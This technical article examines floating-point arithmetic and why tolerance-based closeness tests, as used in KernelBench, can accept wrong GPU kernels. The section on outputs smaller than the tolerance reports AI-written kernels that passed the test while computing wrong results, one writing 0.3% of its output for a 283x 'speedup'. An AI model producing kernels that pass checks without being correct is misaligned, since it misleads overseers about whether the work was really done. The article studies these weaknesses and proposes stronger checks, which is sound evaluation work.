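# Floating-point optimisations that pass tolerance-based output checks

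## Floating-point arithmetic and the closeness test

A GPU kernel is a small program that runs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip used to train and run most AI models. Faster kernels save money and electricity, so engineers put much effort into writing them and, in the last few years, have also used language models to write them. Many of the speedups come from changes to the arithmetic. A faster kernel may add the same numbers in a different order, fuse a multiplication and an addition into one step, ignore parts of the arithmetic standard, or compute with fewer bits.

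Even legitimate optimisations usually change a kernel's output slightly, so developers rarely require the new kernel to match the old one bit for bit. Instead, they use a closeness test, which compares the new kernel's output with that of a slower reference implementation they trust and accepts the kernel if every element is within a set tolerance. This test reliably catches a kernel that multiplies the wrong rows. Partly because of how computers store numbers, it is much less reliable at catching a kernel that mishandles undefined values or one whose output changes slightly from run to run.

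*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), the standard benchmark for AI-written kernels, relies on a closeness test. It gives language models 250 tasks, from single operations to whole neural networks. Each task provides reference code in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and the model has to write a faster replacement that computes the same thing.

### Number formats and rounding

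Computers store fractional numbers in a binary version of scientific notation. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent, and a significand, which is the string of digits that the exponent scales. *Floating-Point Computation*, a chapter of NVIDIA's programming guide, uses −192 as an example. This number equals −1 × 1.5 × 2⁷, so the hardware stores a negative sign, the exponent 7, and the fraction 0.5. The 32-bit format adds a fixed offset of 127 to the exponent, so 7 is stored as 134. The hardware doesn't store the 1 before the binary point, because every normal binary significand begins with 1.

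More exponent bits give a wider range, and more significand bits give finer steps. *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (Khattak and Mikaitis, 2025) lists the precisions and largest values of the four formats that matter most for AI kernels. The unit roundoffs follow from the precisions.

| Format | Total bits | Exponent bits | Significand bits (stored + implicit) | Unit roundoff u | Largest value |
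|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 32 | 8 | 23 + 1 | 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.40 × 10³⁸ |
| TF32 | 19 | 8 | 10 + 1 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.40 × 10³⁸ |
| FP16 | 16 | 5 | 10 + 1 | 2⁻¹¹ ≈ 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 16 | 8 | 7 + 1 | 2⁻⁸ ≈ 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.39 × 10³⁸ |

Most numbers do not fit any of these formats exactly. In binary, 2/3 is the repeating fraction 0.101010…. BF16 keeps eight significant binary digits, so its nearest number is 171/256, or about 0.66797, which is too large by one part in 512. Rounding once to BF16 causes a relative error of at most 2⁻⁸, about 0.4%, as long as the result stays within the format's normal range. This bound is the unit roundoff, u, which *BF16 Component-Product Emulation of FP32 and FP64 GEMM on Intel AMX* (2026) defines as 2⁻ᵖ for a format with p significant binary digits. Some tables, including NVIDIA's, instead list the gap between 1 and the next larger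 number, which is twice the unit roundoff.

The gap between neighbouring floating-point numbers grows with their magnitude. BF16 numbers are 0.0078 apart between 1 and 2, but 2 apart between 256 and 512. The sum 256 + 1 therefore falls exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers, 256 and 258. The usual rule rounds to the nearest number and breaks ties by choosing the one whose significand ends in 0, so the result is 256 and the added 1 is lost.

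*Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores* (Fasi, Higham and colleagues, 2021) describes TF32 as a 19-bit format with the exponent range of FP32 and the precision of FP16. NVIDIA offers it only as a mode of its tensor cores, the GPU units that multiply small matrices. In this mode, a tensor core rounds FP32 inputs to ten stored significand bits, multiplies them exactly, and adds the products to an FP32 total. Everything in memory stays FP32, so a programmer who inspects only the data types cannot tell whether a program uses TF32.

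### Infinity, NaN, signed zero and subnormals

IEEE 754, the standard that nearly all mainstream hardware has followed since 1985, also provides for results that ordinary numbers cannot represent.

A result overflows to infinity when it exceeds the largest finite value of the format. In FP16, 300 × 300 gives +∞ because 90,000 is larger than the maximum, 65,504. An intermediate step can overflow even when the final answer would fit. PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026) gives the example of the vector (10²⁰, 10²⁰), whose length of about 1.41 × 10²⁰ is well inside the range of FP32. The computation squares the entries first, 10⁴⁰ overflows, and the function returns infinity. The same call in 64-bit arithmetic returns the right length.

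NaN ("not a number") is the result of an operation with no defined value, such as 0/0, the square root of −1, or ∞ − ∞. Ordinary arithmetic on a NaN yields another NaN, so a single undefined step early in a program normally shows up in the final output. Importantly for testing, every equality comparison with a NaN is false, even when a NaN is compared with itself.

Floating-point arithmetic has two zeros, +0 and −0. In FP32, multiplying −10⁻³⁰ by 10⁻³⁰ gives −0, because the exact product, −10⁻⁶⁰, is too small to represent and only its sign is kept. Intel's *IEEE Floating-Point Operations* (2026) notes that +0 and −0 compare as equal in its compilers. A later operation can still give different results for the two, since 1 divided by +0 is +∞ and 1 divided by −0 is −∞.

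Subnormals fill the gap between zero and the smallest number that a format can hold at full precision. In FP16 that smallest number is 2⁻¹⁴, about 0.00006. Half of it, 2⁻¹⁵, is a subnormal. Fasi and colleagues multiplied 2⁻¹⁴ by one half on the tensor cores of an NVIDIA V100 and got the correct 2⁻¹⁵. Each halving below 2⁻¹⁴ removes one bit from the significand, until a single bit remains at 2⁻²⁴. A subnormal value is therefore near the bottom of the format's range and less precise than usual. Supporting subnormals takes chip area and time, and some systems replace them with zero ("flush to zero"). *Avoiding breakdown in incomplete factorizations in low precision arithmetic* (2024) notes that Intel's specification of BF16 leaves them out altogether.

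### Why exact equality is the wrong demand

According to the abstract of the current IEEE 754 standard (IEEE, 2019), the input data, the sequence of operations and the destination formats uniquely determine a result. The sequence can vary between programs that compute the same sum. A simple program adds a list of numbers from first to last, whereas a GPU divides the list among thousands of threads and then combines their partial sums. For a dot product of two four-element vectors, NVIDIA contrasts the serial order, ((a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + a₃b₃) + a₄b₄, with the parallel one, (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) + (a₃b₃ + a₄b₄). Both orders comply with the standard and neither result is wrong, but the results may differ in their bits because the two orders round different intermediate sums.

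Matrix hardware also introduces variation. Khattak and Mikaitis report that the tensor cores of NVIDIA's A100 add eight FP16 products and the running total together and round once, whereas an ordinary processor rounds after every addition. The older V100 does the same with four products, so the same matrix multiplication can give different bits on two generations of NVIDIA chips. Tensor cores do not comply with IEEE 754, mainly because the extra rounding logic would be expensive and AI workloads tend to tolerate the error.

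The reference output can also vary. PyTorch does not guarantee identical bits across releases or platforms, and the first matrix of a batched product may differ from the same product computed alone. By default, PyTorch also lets convolutions with FP32 inputs run in TF32 on recent NVIDIA GPUs, so the reference for an FP32 convolution may have only the accuracy of a ten-bit significand. A test for exact equality would reject most valid optimisations because they don't round in the same order as the reference.

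A single tolerance for all operations and shapes is bound to be a compromise, because some accumulate much more rounding error than others. One sample task in KernelBench multiplies a 256 × 131,072 matrix by a 131,072 × 256 matrix, both filled with random numbers from the standard normal distribution. Each output element is a sum of 131,072 products and has a typical size of about 362, the square root of that count. FP32 numbers of this size are 2⁻¹⁵ apart, so each rounding of the running total can be off by up to 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. Seven such errors in the same direction can exceed 10⁻⁴, and the sum involves about 131,000 additions. Errors in random directions mostly cancel, but a correct FP32 kernel can still miss a small absolute tolerance that would be generous for an operation that rounds once.

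### The formula and KernelBench's settings

The usual closeness test compares two outputs element by element. For each pair of elements a and b it requires

|a − b| ≤ atol + rtol · |b|

where atol is the absolute and rtol the relative part of the tolerance. PyTorch's *torch.allclose* applies the condition to all elements and returns a single true or false, so one element outside the tolerance fails the whole output. The relative part does the work for large values. The absolute part is there for values near zero, where even a tiny error is large in relative terms: if the correct answer is exactly 0 and the kernel returns 10⁻⁹, no purely relative tolerance below 100% would accept it.

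In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) reproduce the call that KernelBench makes. The call sets atol and rtol to the same number t, so the allowance is t × (1 + |b|). With t = 10⁻², an output of 100 may be off by 1.01, an output of 1 by 0.02, and an output of 0.001 by about 0.01, ten times its own size. The call takes the reference output first and the new kernel's output second, so b, which scales the relative part of the allowance, comes from the kernel under test. This hardly matters for outputs that are nearly right.

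The first version of KernelBench set the tolerance t at 10⁻² for every task. The later code uses 10⁻⁴ for FP32 and 10⁻² for FP16 and BF16. For comparison, PyTorch publishes default tolerances for *assert_close*, the function its developers use in their own tests.

| Format | *assert_close*, rtol | *assert_close*, atol | KernelBench (later code), rtol and atol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
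| FP16 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |
| BF16 | 1.6 × 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² |

KernelBench's relative tolerance for BF16 is slightly stricter than PyTorch's, but its absolute tolerance for both 16-bit formats is a thousand times as large. Relative to rounding error, the FP32 tolerances are the loosest, since 10⁻⁴ is about 1,700 unit roundoffs and the original 10⁻² was about 168,000. The original value was also 2.6 times the unit roundoff of BF16, which left ample room for precision downgrades, in which kernels compute in fewer bits than the task specifies.

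None of these figures seem to have a theoretical basis. The blogger drisspg (2025) tried to derive PyTorch's defaults from the largest possible error of a single rounding. The relative tolerances were about 22 times that error for FP32, twice for FP16 and four times for BF16, and the blogger's search for the reasoning turned up nothing better than "vibes". This is less serious than it sounds, because an operation with many roundings needs some margin above the error of one, but it does mean that passing the test at a given tolerance doesn't correspond to a fixed level of numerical quality.

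Ouyang and colleagues compare each new kernel with its reference on five random inputs. Only the values vary between inputs, because every task fixes the dimensions of its tensors, and the language model can read those dimensions in the task. To justify using five inputs, they tested 100 generated kernels on 5 inputs and again on 100 inputs. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. In both tests, 50 kernels passed on every input and 19 gave wrong values on every input. The rest failed to compile, crashed or returned the wrong shape.

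That result supports using five draws rather than more from the same distribution, but it doesn't support the choice of distribution. A hundred samples from a standard normal will miss an error that occurs only on values above 50, just as five will. Ouyang and colleagues call random testing a practical approximation, since no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent, and they name formal verification as future work.

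The benchmark's makers revised the tasks later in 2025. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had removed 43 tasks before using the benchmark. In some, the outputs lay within the "10^-2 noise floor", so the tolerance was as large as the answer. Others reduced to a constant. For instance, softmax turns a row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1, so the mean of a softmax over n columns is always 1/n. A kernel can return that constant without reading its input. The lab repaired or replaced such tasks where it judged the defect serious. It also added an optional function that draws inputs from several distributions, including heavy-tailed and strictly positive ones, but inputs still come from the standard normal distribution by default.

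### What the formula cannot express

Some differences between two kernels pass the closeness test at any tolerance. For example, +0 and −0 differ by 0, so a kernel that returns −0 where the reference returns +0 passes even with atol and rtol both set to zero. If a later step divides a positive number by that output, the result is −∞ instead of +∞. Flushing FP32 subnormals to zero also passes in practice, because they are all smaller than 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ in magnitude, far below any absolute tolerance in use.

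Non-finite values need a separate rule because the inequality alone gives wrong results for infinities. If a is 4 and b is +∞, both sides of the inequality are infinite, so the condition holds even though only one output is finite. If both are +∞, the left side is ∞ − ∞, which is NaN, so the condition fails even though the outputs are identical. PyTorch's *torch.isclose* avoids both errors by treating non-finite values as close only if they are equal, so an infinity matches only another infinity of the same sign.

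A NaN does not equal itself, so by default *torch.allclose* does not match it with another NaN. In one of PyTorch's worked examples, the function compares the pair (1.0, NaN) with an identical pair and returns false. It returns true only if the programmer sets the option *equal_nan*, which the KernelBench call leaves off. If a reference output contained a single NaN, no kernel could pass the task, not even an exact copy of the reference. Task writers therefore have to choose inputs that produce no NaN. The test rejects a kernel that creates a NaN on ordinary inputs, but it does not show whether a kernel propagates a NaN in its input, as the reference would, or silently replaces it with zero.

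The closeness test also cannot detect nondeterminism, because it compares one output of the kernel with one output of the reference. A kernel whose additions happen in a different order each time, depending on which thread finishes first, can return different bits on every run and still pass, provided that each answer falls within the tolerance. Testing on five inputs does not help, because each input is new and the test never compares two kernel outputs for the same input. Checking for bitwise determinism requires a second run on identical data.

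The condition also does not relate one element to another. Suppose the correct output is 1 everywhere and a kernel returns 1.009 everywhere. Each element is off by 0.009, less than half the allowance at t = 10⁻². If the next operation sums a thousand of these elements, it returns 1,009 instead of 1,000. A kernel with errors of the same size but random signs would typically be off by about 0.3 in that sum. Both kernels pass an element-wise test, so the test does not distinguish systematic bias from ordinary noise.

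The test compares outputs from only a narrow set of inputs. Among the 67 million standard normal values that fill the two matrices of the sample task above, the largest will typically lie between 5 and 6. The matrices contain no infinities, NaNs or values near the limits of the format. A kernel that fails on such values can therefore pass. For example, softmax computes the exponential of each number in a row and divides it by the sum of the row's exponentials. Careful implementations first subtract the largest number in the row, which prevents overflow and leaves the result mathematically unchanged. A kernel that skips the subtraction runs faster, and it passes on inputs below 6 because its largest exponential is about 400. If a row contains 100, however, e¹⁰⁰ exceeds the range of FP32, so the kernel divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN where the reference returns a fraction close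 to 1. Fixed shapes can also hide errors. If the test uses only one row length, a multiple of 1,024, a kernel can be wrong for every other length and still pass.

### An output smaller than the tolerance

The absolute part of the tolerance can also be larger than every element of the correct output, so a kernel that returns only zeros passes. Agarwal and colleagues tested AI-written kernels in BF16 on 60 single-operation tasks from KernelBench. One task applies softmax to a matrix of 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns. Since each row adds up to 1, the average correct element is 1/393,216, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the largest element in the whole output was 4.02 × 10⁻⁶. The BF16 tolerance of 10⁻² is about 4,000 times the average element. When the kernel returns all zeros, b is 0 and so is the relative part of the tolerance, but the difference is at most 4.02 × 10⁻⁶, which is far below atol. Zeros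 also pass at the stricter FP32 tolerance, which is about 40 times the average element.

Two kernels in the study passed this way. The first split each row into chunks of 1,024 elements and applied softmax to each chunk separately, so each row added up to 384, the number of chunks, instead of 1. Its elements were 384 times too large, but at around 0.001 they were still only a tenth of the tolerance. The kernel scored a speedup of 1.74, and Agarwal and colleagues took it for their best result for two days. The second kernel wrote to just 0.3% of its output and scored a speedup of 283. The researchers investigated it only because no kernel can read and write that much memory so quickly. The language model produced both kernels among its ordinary samples and had not been trained to exploit the test.

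An output of zeros passed at the BF16 tolerance on four of the 60 tasks: the softmax, two tasks that compute or divide by a norm, and one that takes a minimum. On two of these, the softmax and the Frobenius norm, zeros also passed at the FP32 tolerance. The defect is thus confined to a few tasks and, unlike the treatment of NaN or signed zero, is simple to fix. Agarwal and colleagues divide the square root of the summed squared differences by the square root of the summed squares of the reference output, and require a ratio below 0.02. An output of zeros has a ratio of exactly 1, whatever the scale of the reference output. For softmax they also check that each row adds up to 1, and either check exposes both faulty kernels.

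It is easy to design tasks whose correct outputs are too small for the tolerance. Agarwal and colleagues built their own benchmark of 12 tasks from recommender systems. In the first draft, the largest correct output in one task was 0.0125, barely above the BF16 tolerance, so they had to rescale its inputs. Larger tensors can make the problem worse. The revision of KernelBench enlarged many tasks so that they would run long enough to time accurately, but each column added to a softmax makes the average correct element smaller while the tolerance stays the same.

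## Reassociation: regrouping additions

Closeness tests exist largely because faster kernels add the same numbers in a different order. Reassociation means regrouping or reordering additions or multiplications as if the grouping did not affect the result. In ordinary algebra, (a + b) + c always equals a + (b + c), but in floating-point arithmetic the two can differ. The difference is usually only in the last few bits, and the regrouped sum is often more accurate. On some inputs, however, the two groupings give completely different answers. Regrouping can also delete code that a programmer wrote to control rounding error.

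### Why compilers and kernel writers regroup sums

A simple loop adds the elements of an array to a running total one at a time. Each addition depends on the previous total, so hardware that could do thousands of additions at once has to do these in sequence. Regrouping the additions into partial sums that don't depend on one another lets the hardware compute those sums at the same time.

Monniaux (2008) gives a minimal example in *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*. The original loop computes s = s + t[i] for every element of an array t. The rewritten loop keeps two totals, one for elements with even indexes and one for elements with odd indexes, and adds them at the end. For four elements, ((t₀ + t₁) + t₂) + t₃ becomes (t₀ + t₂) + (t₁ + t₃). A processor with vector instructions, which apply one operation to several numbers at once, can then update both totals in a single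 step.

The C standard forbids this change because it relies on addition being associative. Intel's compiler made it anyway by default. When Monniaux asked for precise arithmetic, the compiler did not change the loop and reported "modifying order of reduction not allowed under given switches". The test versions of GCC vectorised the loop only with a fast-math flag, which relaxes the arithmetic rules.

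GCC still adds floating-point numbers in source order by default. In *When SIMD Fails*, Godbolt (2025) compiled a loop that sums 65,536 integers, and GCC split the sum into eight subtotals. When the loop summed floating-point numbers instead, the compiled code handled eight elements per pass but added them one at a time to a single total. GCC produced the faster version with eight subtotals once a source annotation allowed it to treat arithmetic in that function as associative.

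GPU programmers regroup additions by hand, and a strict compiler setting does not prevent this regrouping. In a common design that NVIDIA describes, the threads of each block sum their share of the data in parallel, and the program then adds the block totals one after another. Changing the number of threads per block changes how the additions are grouped. An engineer who tests 128, 256 and 512 threads to find the fastest setting is therefore also choosing between three slightly different results.

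### How far apart two groupings can be

Most regroupings change the result very little. One of NVIDIA's examples adds A, B and C, the smallest FP32 numbers above 2, 1 and 8 respectively. (A + B) + C and A + (B + C) are both close to 11 and differ in the last bit, by about 9.5 × 10⁻⁷. KernelBench's current FP32 tolerance allows a difference of about 0.0012 for results of that size, more than a thousand times as much.

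The difference can also be as large as the answer. FP32 numbers near 10⁸ are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸:

- (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ = 10⁸ − 10⁸ = 0
- 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) = 1 + 0 = 1

Grouping can also decide whether a sum overflows. The largest FP32 number is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so:

- (3 × 10³⁸ + 3 × 10³⁸) − 3 × 10³⁸ = ∞ − 3 × 10³⁸ = ∞
- 3 × 10³⁸ + (3 × 10³⁸ − 3 × 10³⁸) = 3 × 10³⁸

Each operation in these four lines follows IEEE 754. A closeness test would reject either change if the test inputs included such numbers, but standard normal inputs are never close to them.

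### Error bounds for a sum

A single addition returns (a + b)(1 + δ), where δ is at most u in magnitude, as *CertiSum* (2026), a paper on making AI training reproducible to the bit, sets out. Each addition therefore contributes an error of at most u times the size of the partial sum it produces. That partial sum is no larger than the sum of the absolute values of the terms in it. If we add up these contributions, each term xᵢ counts once for every addition it passes through. If no term passes through more than h additions, the total error is, to first order, at most

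h · u · Σ|xᵢ|

*Precision-aware Deterministic and Probabilistic Error Bounds for Floating Point Summation* (Hallman and Ipsen, 2022) proves that, for every possible order of additions, the rounding error is at most h · u · Σ|xᵢ| times a factor of (1 + u)ʰ. Here h is the largest number of additions any term passes through, and u is the unit roundoff. The extra factor stays close to 1 until h approaches 1/u, so it is omitted below. In a sequential sum of n terms, the first term passes through all n − 1 additions, so the bound is (n − 1) · u · Σ|xᵢ|. Pairwise summation adds neighbouring terms, then neighbouring pairs, and so on. Each term passes through at most ⌈log₂ n⌉ additions (log₂ n rounded up), so the bound falls to ⌈log₂ n⌉ · u · Σ|xᵢ|.

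High-performance libraries usually use a method in between, summing blocks of perhaps 128 or 256 terms and then adding the block totals, because pairwise summation tends to run slowly on parallel machines (Blanchard, Higham and Mary, 2020, *A Class of Fast and Accurate Summation Algorithms*). The table gives the bounds for 1,048,576 (2²⁰) terms in FP32.

| Order of additions | Most additions any term passes through (h) | Error bound as a fraction of Σ\|xᵢ\| |
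|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1,048,575 | 6.2 × 10⁻² |
| Sequential within blocks of 128, then across blocks | 8,318 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pairwise within blocks of 256, then sequential across blocks | 4,103 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Pairwise throughout | 20 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |

These are worst cases, in which every rounding goes in the same direction. Hallman and Ipsen show that if the rounding errors average to zero, then with high probability the error grows only with the square root of h. That assumption can fail when the running total has few bits.

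For positive random inputs, sequential and pairwise sums both have errors well within the tolerance. A thousand numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 add up to about 500, and KernelBench's FP32 tolerance allows an error of 0.05 in that sum. The worst-case error is 0.03 for a sequential sum and 0.0003 for a pairwise one. Treating the rounding errors as random gives typical errors of about 0.0002 and 0.00001, respectively.

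With a million such numbers, the sum is about 500,000 and the allowance is 50. The worst-case error for a sequential sum is about 30,000, so a pass is no longer guaranteed, but the typical error is only about 7. The typical error for a pairwise sum is about 0.01, which is hundreds of times smaller, but both typical errors are small enough to pass the test.

### Terms that nearly cancel

The bounds are relative to Σ|xᵢ|, which can be much larger than the sum itself when positive and negative terms cancel. The relative error of the result is at most h · u multiplied by the condition number, Σ|xᵢ| / |Σxᵢ|. The condition number is 1 when all terms have the same sign and grows without limit as the true sum approaches zero. For 10⁸ + 1 − 10⁸ it is about 2 × 10⁸, so the bound on the relative error of a sequential sum is about 24, or 2,400%. This bound is useless because even an answer of zero has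 a relative error of only 100%.

Ordinary test data also contain near-cancellations. In the sample KernelBench matrix multiplication, a typical output element has a magnitude of about 362, but the one closest to zero among the 65,536 will probably be around 0.007. A sequential FP32 sum would typically be off by about 0.001 there, more than a tenth of the correct value. That error passes at KernelBench's original tolerance of 10⁻², as would an output of zero. It fails at the later tolerance of 10⁻⁴, even though the kernel only added FP32 numbers in sequence. For elements this close to zero, the test result depends mostly on atol.

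### How simplification deletes compensated summation

Programmers who need an accurate sum can keep track of what each addition loses. William Kahan published such a method, compensated summation, in 1965. Besides the running total s, the program keeps a correction c, which starts at zero. For each new term x it computes:

1. y = x − c
2. t = s + y
3. c = (t − s) − y
4. s = t

In step 3, t − s is how much the total changed, and y is how much it should have changed. The difference is the rounding error, which the program subtracts from the next term.

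Suppose s is 10⁸ in FP32 and the program adds 1 eight times. A plain loop returns 10⁸, because each 1 rounds away. In the compensated loop, the first 1 also rounds away, but c becomes −1, so the next y is 2. That rounds away too, and the following y is 3. At the fifth step, y is 5, which is more than half the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers, so the total rises to 10⁸ + 8. This is 3 too high, so c becomes 3. The last three additions bring c back to 0, and the loop ends with exactly 10⁸ + 8.

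In real arithmetic, step 3 always sets c to zero, because t is s + y and so (t − s) − y equals ((s + y) − s) − y. A compiler that is allowed to reassociate can therefore replace c with 0. Step 1 then reduces to y = x, leaving the plain loop, with one arithmetic operation per term instead of four. A person or a language model tidying up the source code could make the same simplification, and checking the compiler flags would not reveal it.

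The loss of accuracy can be large. Blanchard and colleagues give an error bound of about 2u · Σ|xᵢ| for compensated summation, regardless of the number of terms. Hallman and Ipsen derive a coefficient of 3u instead of 2u, which makes little practical difference. Blanchard and colleagues also tested a faster hybrid that applies the correction only when adding block totals. With blocks of 400 terms, the hybrid needs 1% more arithmetic than a plain sum. On random FP32 vectors of up to 10⁸ elements, with blocks of 128, its error was up to a thousand times smaller than that of ordinary blocked summation.

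A closeness test would probably miss the deletion. On the million random numbers above, the compensated loop returns a sum correct to nearly the last bit. The simplified loop is typically off by about 7, but the test allows 50, so it passes, and it runs faster. Monniaux argues that compilers should leave such algorithms alone because their designers chose the order of operations to limit rounding error.

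### When the reference is less accurate

There is still a strong case for regrouping, because parallel sums have shorter chains of additions and therefore lower error bounds. In *Precision & Performance*, Whitehead and Fit-Florea (2011) computed the dot product of two random four-element vectors in FP32. The exact answer was 0.0559587528. Adding in serial order gave 0.0559588074, while adding the two halves separately gave 0.0559587478, with an error about eleven times smaller. They report that parallel sums are usually much more accurate than serial ones.

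If the reference uses the serial order and the kernel uses the parallel one, a closeness test measures a difference of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and counts all of it as the kernel's error, although more than nine-tenths of it comes from the reference in this example. The difference is within KernelBench's tolerance, but stricter tests can reject good kernels because of the reference's error. *Beyond atol and rtol* (2026) reports that PyTorch's default tolerances flagged 24% of the runs of correct kernels from Liger-Kernel, a library of hand-written GPU kernels, often because the low-precision reference was less accurate than the kernel.

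*KernelBench-Verified* (2026) found a similar effect in AI-written kernels. On single-operation tasks, 99% of the kernels by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed at a tolerance of 10⁻³, but only 83% passed at 10⁻⁴. The paper attributes the drop to valid kernels that sum in a different order from PyTorch, mostly in tasks with large sums. This is plausible, but the lower pass rate alone cannot show whether the kernels or the reference outputs were further from the true sums. The average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25 at the stricter tolerance because the failed kernels were on tasks where the model's code was comparatively slow.

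Comparing both outputs with a more precise result can show which is more accurate. FP64, the 64-bit format, has a unit roundoff of 2⁻⁵³, about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶, so a sequential FP64 sum of a million terms has an error of at most about 10⁻¹⁰ × Σ|xᵢ|. Unless the terms cancel severely, this error hardly affects a comparison between two FP32 sums. In the overflow example, FP64 returns 3 × 10³⁸ for both groupings, so if the kernel returns that number and the reference returns infinity, the reference is wrong.

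*MetaKernelBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written kernels, builds this comparison into its test. It converts the floating-point inputs to FP64 and runs the reference again to obtain a more precise output z. With u as the kernel's output, v as the ordinary reference output and ε as the gap between 1 and the next larger number in their format, it requires

max|u − z| ≤ 3 · max(max|v − z|, ε · max|z|)

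Here u is an output, not the unit roundoff. The kernel's largest error may be at most three times the reference's largest error. The ε term keeps this limit from being too strict when the reference happens to be almost exact.

For Whitehead and Fit-Florea's dot product, the rule accepts the parallel sum when the serial sum is the reference. When the parallel sum is the reference, the rule allows an error of about 2 × 10⁻⁸ and rejects the serial sum, whose error is 5.5 × 10⁻⁸. KernelBench's test accepts the result in both cases. The rule would also catch the deleted compensation in the sum of a million random numbers, where it allows an error of about 0.2 instead of 50.

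A comparison with an FP64 reference still needs a threshold. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) compares kernels with an FP64 result computed on a CPU, using a separate absolute tolerance for each operation and number format. On a set of 24 kernels built for the study, this method, combined with a wider range of inputs, caught all nine faulty kernels and accepted all 15 correct ones. *MetaKernelBench* sets its threshold at a factor of three, and because it checks only the largest error in the output, it can miss a large relative error in a small element.

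FP64 sums can also suffer from cancellation. Monniaux gives the example of (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰, which is 0 in FP64 instead of 1. All three numbers are within FP32's range, so a kernel could receive them as inputs. If the reference adds them in this order, it returns 0 in both formats, and a comparison against the FP64 result would count a regrouped kernel's correct answer of 1 as an error.

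## Results that differ from run to run

Regrouping a sum can change its result, but a kernel that always uses the same grouping returns the same bits on every run. In many GPU programs, the grouping can depend on which thread finishes first, how many other requests the GPU is processing, or which type of GPU runs the program. Most of the resulting outputs pass a closeness test, so engineers tend to notice the variation later, when they can't repeat a training run or when a language model gives different answers to the same question.

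The word "nondeterminism" can refer to the loss of any of three properties. A kernel can have one of them and lack the others.

| Property | The output keeps the same bits when | Common reason for losing it |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise determinism | the same program runs again on the same input and GPU | Atomic additions take effect in a varying order |
| Batch invariance | the number of other inputs in the batch changes | The kernel splits its sums differently for small and large batches |
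| Cross-hardware reproducibility | the program moves to another type of GPU | The library picks another kernel, or the matrix hardware rounds differently |

### Atomic additions

In the parallel sums described above, each thread block (a group of threads that runs on one of the GPU's processor cores) sums its own share of the data. It can then use an atomic addition to add the result to a total in the GPU's global memory, which every block can access. The hardware guarantees that no block's result is lost when many blocks do this at once, but it does not guarantee the order in which the results are added.

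*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that the BF16 sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0 depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose three blocks add these numbers to a BF16 total that starts at zero. BF16 numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so adding less than 0.0039 to a total of 1 leaves it at 1.

- If 1.0 arrives last, the total goes from 0.0016 to 0.0043 and then to 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078.
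- If 1.0 arrives second, the total goes from 0.0016 to 1.0016, which rounds to 1. Adding 0.0027 gives 1.0027, which also rounds to 1.

Two of the six possible orders return 1.0078 and the other four return 1. The exact sum is 1.0043. KernelBench's BF16 tolerance allows a difference of about 0.02 here, and PyTorch's default BF16 tolerance allows about 0.016, so both results pass whichever one the reference returned. In FP32 the two orders happen to agree for these numbers.

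*Kernel Contracts* (Veit, 2026) proposes detecting such a kernel by running it 100 times on the same input and counting a single differing bit as a failure. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier et al., 2024) describes running PyTorch operations 10,000 times on an NVIDIA H100 and finding nine whose results varied. The results varied more on larger inputs, which give the threads more chances to change order, so a test on a small tensor can miss the problem. The average relative variation was never more than about 5 × 10⁻⁶, a twentieth of KernelBench's relative tolerance for FP32.

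### A thousand models with different weights

Training repeats the same operations many times, and each step starts from the weights that the previous step produced, so differences can carry from one step to the next. Shanmugavelu and colleagues measured this effect on a small GraphSAGE network, a neural network for data with links between items. It sorted 2,708 scientific papers into seven subjects, using their text and the citations between them. The only nondeterministic operation was PyTorch's *index_add*, which adds rows of one array to selected rows of another. After ten passes through the data, no two of the 1,000 models had the same weights, although they had similar losses (the error that training minimises).

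Shanmugavelu and colleagues compared the models' outputs with those of a fully deterministic pipeline and found small differences. On average, 16% of the output elements differed when only training was nondeterministic, 12% when only inference was, and 21% when both were. The average relative difference was about 5 × 10⁻⁶ or less in every case. Models with unique weights therefore need not behave differently in any way a user would notice.

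However, small differences can grow during training. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026), a paper on image generators whose output depends on the batch, cites Summers and Dinneen's finding that changing one bit of a network's initial parameters led to vastly different final models. Ten passes with a small network are a milder test.

### Sums that depend on the batch

Language models also give varying answers during inference, and atomic additions are a popular explanation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) disputes it. The lab multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits each time. Inference usually needs no atomic additions, because GPUs can add partial sums quickly in a fixed order.

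The lab instead attributes the differences to batch size. A server processes requests from many users together, and the kernels' strategy depends on how many there are. When a matrix multiplication has many rows, each core can compute entire dot products by itself. With few rows, this would leave most cores idle, so a fast kernel splits each dot product into segments, computes them on different cores and adds the partial results. Engineers call this split-K because K is the dimension being summed over. The kernel may also switch to a tensor-core instruction that adds in a different order. A user who sends the same prompt twice can therefore get different bits if other people's requests have changed the batch size.

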